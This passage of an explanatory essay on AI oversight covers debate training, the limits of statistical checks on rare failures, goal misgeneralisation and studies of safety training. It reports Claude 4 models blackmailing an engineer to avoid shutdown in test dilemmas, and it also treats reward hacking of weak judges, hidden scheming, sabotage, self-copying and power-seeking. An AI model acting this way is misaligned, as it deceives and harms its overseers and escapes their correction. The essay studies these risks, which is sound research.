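A year later, three of the four researchers behind the safety case contributed to a paper by Bowkis and colleagues that raises a further problem. An assessment of whether a new system is safe usually combines many uncertain results. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a system isn't scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false. Adding more studies that rely on the theory can't remove that risk, however convincing each one is. Debate can test whether a particular study is sound, but existing versions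 have no good way to combine uncertain results that depend on each other. Someone also has to judge how much each study matters, and experts may disagree.

### Recent experiments with debate

In early experiments, debate tended to help when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and helped much less when everyone had the same information. Most of these experiments used debaters that hadn't been trained against a judge, so the results couldn't show whether debate keeps working once debaters learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

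Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge stayed fixed during training and never saw the correct answers. In the ordinary version, the judge decided whether the solution was right. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic that argued against the solution. If a share $r$ of the judge's eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of $r$ and the critic $1-r$.

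Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its real accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, the judge's accuracy held roughly steady for much longer, and the solver kept most of its gains.

| Training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and correct answers. The gain of two percentage points is small, but the stability is more important because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

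In Kenton and colleagues' early runs of debate training, the critic wrote longer and longer objections, and because the judge favoured long ones, it soon won almost every debate. They prevented this by limiting objections to 150 words, though the limit also leaves less room for honest explanations. They expect that debate training will usually end with the critic fooling the judge unless developers restrict the players. Developers could easily notice a critic that wins every debate, but without the correct answers they would struggle to detect one that misleads the judge only on the hardest problems. The researchers had the correct answers and used them to measure their results.

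*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that, without any training, a critic helped on code and logic problems only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. In two pairings of models that got no benefit from debate, the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken. Letting the debaters reply to each other made no measurable difference. In training, however, Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round made up for a weaker judge.

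Debate also assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) supports this, since models were most persuasive when they defended positions they appeared to believe. But they sometimes produced more elaborate, higher-quality arguments for the opposite position, so a judge who rewards well-made arguments could favour the wrong side.

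The choice of judge may matter as much as the rules. If the finding in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) holds more widely, experiments with weak AI judges may underestimate how much debate would help people. The finding would also be a problem for Buhl and colleagues' safety case, in which a model has to stand in for the human judges, because that model would have to imitate how people change their minds as well as what they conclude.

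Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't. Non-experts would use the method, and experts would check the results. The support company could do this with its own engineers, who can diagnose some crashes that its supervisors can't. If debate helped the supervisors reach the engineers' conclusions, that would be good evidence for using it on similar crashes. For crashes that the engineers can't diagnose either, the company would still have to assume that the method generalises.

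## Does it cover rare and irreversible decisions?

Suppose the support company solves its judging problem, so that its engineers can grade any reply correctly. They grade 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no serious failure. This is good evidence that the assistant rarely fails, but a deployment of 10 million conversations could still include many serious failures.

### What clean checks can rule out

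If the assistant fails at a rate $p$, the chance that $n$ random checks all come back clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the checks leave plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 10,000 checks without a failure, the engineers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, which could still mean up to about 3,000 failures in 10 million conversations. The company can recover from misquoting the refund period 3,000 times by apologising, but somebody may die if the assistant tells 3,000 customers to open a router that is still plugged in.

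More random checking is a slow way to improve on this. To show that a deployment of $N$ conversations will have fewer than one failure on average, the engineers need about $3N$ clean checks. For 10 million conversations, that is about 30 million checks, which would take 1,250 people a year at five minutes per check.

Training has the same limitation, because the reward can only penalise failures that occur during training. Suppose a failure happens once in 10 million conversations and destroys as much value as a million good replies create. It lowers the true average value of a reply by 10%, but a sample of a million conversations will usually contain no such failure, so the sample average won't reflect the loss. Training on other conversations may well make the failure less likely, since networks generalise, but developers can't tell from the average reward whether it has.

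The estimate of 3,000 also assumes that future conversations resemble the graded ones. One model answers every customer, so a single new trigger can cause many failures at once. If a faulty software release makes routers show a misleading error message, the assistant could give the same dangerous advice thousands of times in one afternoon, however good its record was before the release.

Developers can set a much lower limit on the possible failure rate if they know which conversations are dangerous. Suppose serious harm is possible only in conversations about electrical faults, which make up one in 1,000. A random sample of 10,000 conversations contains about ten of them. If developers instead check 10,000 conversations about electrical faults and find no failures, the failure rate among such conversations is below 0.03%, and the rate across all conversations is below 3 in 10 million. Finding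 no failures in the random sample would show only that the overall rate is below 3,000 in 10 million. But targeted checks work only for dangers that developers have thought of and can reproduce without hurting anyone.

### Decisions that nobody can practise

Now suppose the company lets the assistant send software updates to customers' routers. If a bad update breaks one router, the company can replace it, but a bad update to all two million could cut them off from the network, where no later update could reach them. The assistant can practise on test routers, but it can't practise the decision to update two million real ones, because a mistake there would cause the harm that practice is meant to prevent. Christiano's low-stakes assumption excludes such decisions.

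In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats this as the central difficulty in controlling what an advanced AI system is motivated to do. He is concerned with rogue behaviour, such as sabotage or a system copying itself out of its developers' control. He calls a situation a "dangerous input" if rogue behaviour could succeed there. Developers can safely train and test a system only on other inputs, and must then rely on it to behave well on the dangerous ones. He calls this "generalization without room for mistakes", because developers can't recover from a full loss of control and try again.

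He doesn't think this is hopeless in itself. People trust a close friend not to kill them even though the friend has never had the chance, and engineers landed people on the moon on the first attempt. And the system only has to behave well on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet. If it handles the first of them well, developers have some evidence that their methods work, although each new kind of dangerous input is another first attempt.

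The difficulty of judging outputs is one of several things that make the problem harder. Developers also can't provide some inputs that would be harmless, such as a world in which someone has cured cancer, and tasks that take months yield too few examples to train on. Fewer inputs are safe as systems improve. Talking to a weak system is safe, but even a test conversation with a system that could manipulate almost anyone would put the testers at risk.

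Carlsmith breaks the problem into four steps:

1. The system follows instructions on safe inputs, and developers can accurately evaluate whether it does.
2. It isn't faking this good behaviour to mislead them.
3. Nothing else about dangerous inputs makes it stop following instructions.
4. The instructions themselves rule out rogue behaviour.

Training on the target task belongs to the first step. It can cover every safe input that developers can collect and grade, and they can search for further inputs on which the system misbehaves. Correcting these failures could keep causing new ones elsewhere, though Carlsmith thinks a thorough search should at least reveal this. He considers the second step the hardest, because a system that hides its aims well enough behaves just like a safe one in tests.

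*Giving AIs safe motivations* illustrates the third step with an example about American football. Throughout its training, a system can press a button that gives it more computing power, which helps with a wide variety of tasks, and developers train it not to. They never let it meet fans of the Miami Dolphins during training. They can learn a good deal about whether it would press the button with Dolphins fans by first testing it on other groups they kept out of training, such as fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills. If it doesn't press the button with any of these three groups, it very probably won't with Dolphins fans.

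That inference is convincing because the step to Dolphins fans closely resembles steps developers have already tested. The step from having no real power to having some may not resemble any of them. Developers could try to fool the system into thinking a harmless test offers real power, but models already recognise many tests, and Carlsmith doesn't think developers can count on fooling a more capable one.

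### Two goals that fit the same training

A system can pass every safe test and fail later without hiding anything. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Langosco, Koch and colleagues, who also ran the maze experiment described at the beginning, trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end.

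The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its developers didn't intend.

A reward for getting the coin, $R$, and a reward for reaching the right-hand end, $R'$, are equal on every training level. A policy that seeks the coin therefore earns the same reward as one that runs right, so the reward favors neither, even with more training of this kind. Which one the agent learns depends on the network and the training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect unintended goals to be easier to learn when they are simpler or bring more frequent rewards.

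An average score can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a later version of the experiment, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin 59% of the time. A baseline agent got it 55.5% of the time, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive, not that it had half learned the goal.

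When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level and then coped with coins anywhere. If an agent that ignores randomly placed coins misses 44.5% of them, as the baseline figure suggests, then ignoring them in 2% of levels loses it about 0.9% of the total reward. The loss is small, but it recurs throughout training, so the algorithm can reduce it. No fixed share is enough for every task, though. In a maze where the reward lay near the top right corner, the agent kept relying on location until the researchers had spread the reward over quite a large area.

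For such cases, Leike proposes scoring the agent in the new levels and retraining it. That is reasonable in CoinRun, where a missed coin does no harm, but it doesn't help if the first wrong choice disables two million routers. The 2% remedy has a similar limit because it needs examples in which the intended and unintended goals lead to different actions. For an irreversible decision, developers may not be able to produce those examples safely.

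### Does safety training reach new settings?

Developers who can't train on the dangerous decision have to train on something else and hope the good behaviour carries over. Anthropic studied this because models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes took extreme actions in fictional workplace dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) mainly blames gaps in Claude 4's safety training for its behaviour in the dilemmas. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, which had been enough for models used mostly for chatting but didn't prepare Claude 4 to act on its own with software tools, as it did in the dilemmas. The researchers narrowed this gap with a simple change, adding descriptions of tools to the chat training and making the background instructions more varied. Behaviour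 in the dilemmas then improved faster, even though the tools were not useful for any of the training requests.

They also compared training on situations close to the test with training on something quite different. The test score is the average rate of misbehaviour in dilemmas where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. All the models started from Claude Sonnet 4.

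| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also reasons about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Chats in which it advises a *user* who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

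Surprisingly, most of the misbehaviour remained after training on the plain examples of good behaviour, even though every example showed the model declining an opportunity much like those in the test. The advice chats worked about as well as the largest set of dilemmas and used only a 28th as much text, although the model gives advice in them rather than acting. The quality of the chats mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for it, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

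Another drawback of training on test-like dilemmas was that it reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate, broader audits. The model that trained on advice chats did best on one such audit. Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas.

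This result is not evidence against the original proposal by Leike, a co-author of this work, because the dilemmas were not the target task. They were a small sample of the situations in which a model might do something terrible, and nobody can list the rest. The result is evidence against training on a narrow proxy and then testing on the same proxy. However, developers still have to use some proxy for decisions that are too dangerous to practise.

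### Teaching principles first

In alignment midtraining, developers train a model on documents about how an AI system should behave, after it has learned from general text and before they train it as an assistant. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents about Claude's principles, along with stories about well-behaved AI systems, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical later training can adopt different values, depending on which principles they read about first. When a system's training fits two goals, as in CoinRun, the documents might determine which one it learns.

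Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) found that the effect of midtraining faded as the tests became less similar to the training documents. OpenAI midtrained one model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well and another on the same number about systems that behave badly, then trained both in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The first model gave better answers than the second on multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on. The two scored about the same on most of the chat tests, and on tests where they acted on their own, neither differed significantly on average from a model with no midtraining.

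*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026) shows how fragile the effect can be. The researchers invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading ships. Under its charter, the dispatcher must share work fairly, and cost is never mentioned. They midtrained a model on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then gave it 8,192 examples of the job. In every example, the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest, so the examples fitted both fairness and profit. In later cases where the right crew was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

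They then repeated the experiment with 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, changed to favour the cheaper crew over the fair one. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still recalled the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so developers who only asked about its principles would not have noticed the change in its behaviour.

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough to teach the intended goal, and here 2% of examples were enough to undo it. In both cases, the few examples that separated two goals had more influence than the many that didn't. Even rare grading errors could therefore do a lot of damage. Suppose the support company's supervisors are right 98% of the time but always reward the cheaper option when cost conflicts with safety. The assistant could then learn which to put first only from those wrongly graded examples.

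Baines and colleagues also tested rules that they described to the models but never demonstrated in the examples of the job. Midtraining raised one model's compliance with these rules from 19% to 53%, and another's from 26% to 37%. Even the better model still broke them about half the time, so it can't safely be trusted with an irreversible decision. The researchers ran most versions of the experiment only once, mainly in a single invented world, and they expect leading AI companies to have better methods.

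There is also evidence that training good behaviour in some situations can improve it in others. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They report improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, and say that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Kutasov and colleagues found that combining several kinds of safety training added to their effects. Varied training therefore seems to prepare models better for unseen decisions than a large amount of one kind. But all these results come from tests that researchers could run safely, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that a perfect score on their tests guarantees safety.

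### The price of practising for real

Developers could instead let the system learn from real decisions and accept some mistakes. Suppose the assistant has to make about 20 bad updates before training stops it from making more. This takes about 2,000 updates if one in 100 is bad, and 200,000 if one in 10,000 is. A lower failure rate makes training take longer but doesn't reduce the number of bad updates. The company can easily pay for 20 broken routers, but not for 20 updates that each disable every router it has sold.

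The developer can avoid most of this damage by requiring approval. The assistant proposes an update, an engineer approves or rejects it, and training uses the engineer's decision as the reward. The assistant then practises on real requests without breaking anything, as long as the engineers recognise bad updates. This is probably the best way to train for many irreversible decisions.

But an assistant that works under approval has a slightly different task from one that works alone. If it is penalized little for rejected proposals, it may learn to propose risky updates and rely on the engineer to catch mistakes. That habit becomes dangerous once the company stops requiring approval. The company can avoid this shift by always requiring the engineer's approval, but updates will then be slower and take up the engineer's time.

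### Is a new opportunity itself a shift?

If deployment matches training exactly, whatever would make a system misbehave after release comes up just as often in training, where developers who can recognise the misbehaviour will train against it. To behave well in training and badly afterwards, the system has to respond to some difference between the two. This holds even for a system with bad intentions, as long as it can't tell training from deployment. The system's beliefs therefore matter as well as its inputs. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, points out that models may behave differently when they think they are in training.

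The objection is that no training set can remove the shift caused by the assistant's growing power. Until the company lets the assistant control every router without needing approval, training can't include a real opportunity to use that control, because providing one would already be dangerous. The assistant can also gain power by becoming more capable. Suppose customers sometimes paste server passwords into their messages by mistake. A weak assistant can do nothing with a password, but a more capable version might be able to take over the server. Comparing old and new inputs would show no shift, because the messages are the same.

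Tests on real data only partly cover rare and irreversible decisions. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* recommends testing models on records of real high-stakes work, such as their use by researchers inside AI companies. But these records come from the past, which differs systematically from the future, and models may eventually learn to recognise them. The essay recommends these tests mainly because they make sabotage harder and gain time.

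Defenders of online training can reply that the system will keep learning as its opportunities grow. Whether this prevents harm depends on whether the system is updated before it first misuses a new opportunity. Suppose the assistant has a one-in-10,000 chance of misusing the opportunity at each decision. If the company retrains weekly, after about 5,000 decisions, there is a 39% chance of at least one misuse before the first update. If it retrains ten times as often, the chance falls to about 5%. That is low enough when the company can repair the harm, but it is still a substantial risk when the harm is irreversible.

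Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows on a small scale how a change in opportunity can matter. An agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. The researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless, because it had learned to value keys when they were scarce.

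Training on the target task could teach a system to seek power if the task rewards it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives the example of an AI chief executive trained by running a business over long periods. The system would earn more if it gathered resources and influence and avoided being replaced, so matching training to deployment would strengthen those habits. The essay repeats an early 2024 estimate of a 20% to 25% chance that this kind of training turns out to be a catastrophic problem, and still treats it as the most worrying route to misalignment. It also says that developers had not yet done much training of this kind, so the argument remains largely untested.

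Carlsmith suggests that developers keep the two kinds of change apart by making a system more capable only while it has no dangerous options, then testing it thoroughly, and only then giving it new powers. He compares this with trusting a person whose character you know, instead of giving them an intelligence-enhancing drug and a chance to rob you on the same day. He also argues that each generation of systems only has to be safe enough to help with the next, so developers needn't ensure good behaviour all the way to superintelligence in one step.

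The support company can also make the decision itself less dangerous. It could limit the assistant to updating 100 routers on the first day and 1,000 on the second, with a pause after each batch, so that each update reaches only a small share of customers. The assistant can then practise, because its mistakes can be repaired. The limit does not protect the company from an assistant that is able to remove it.
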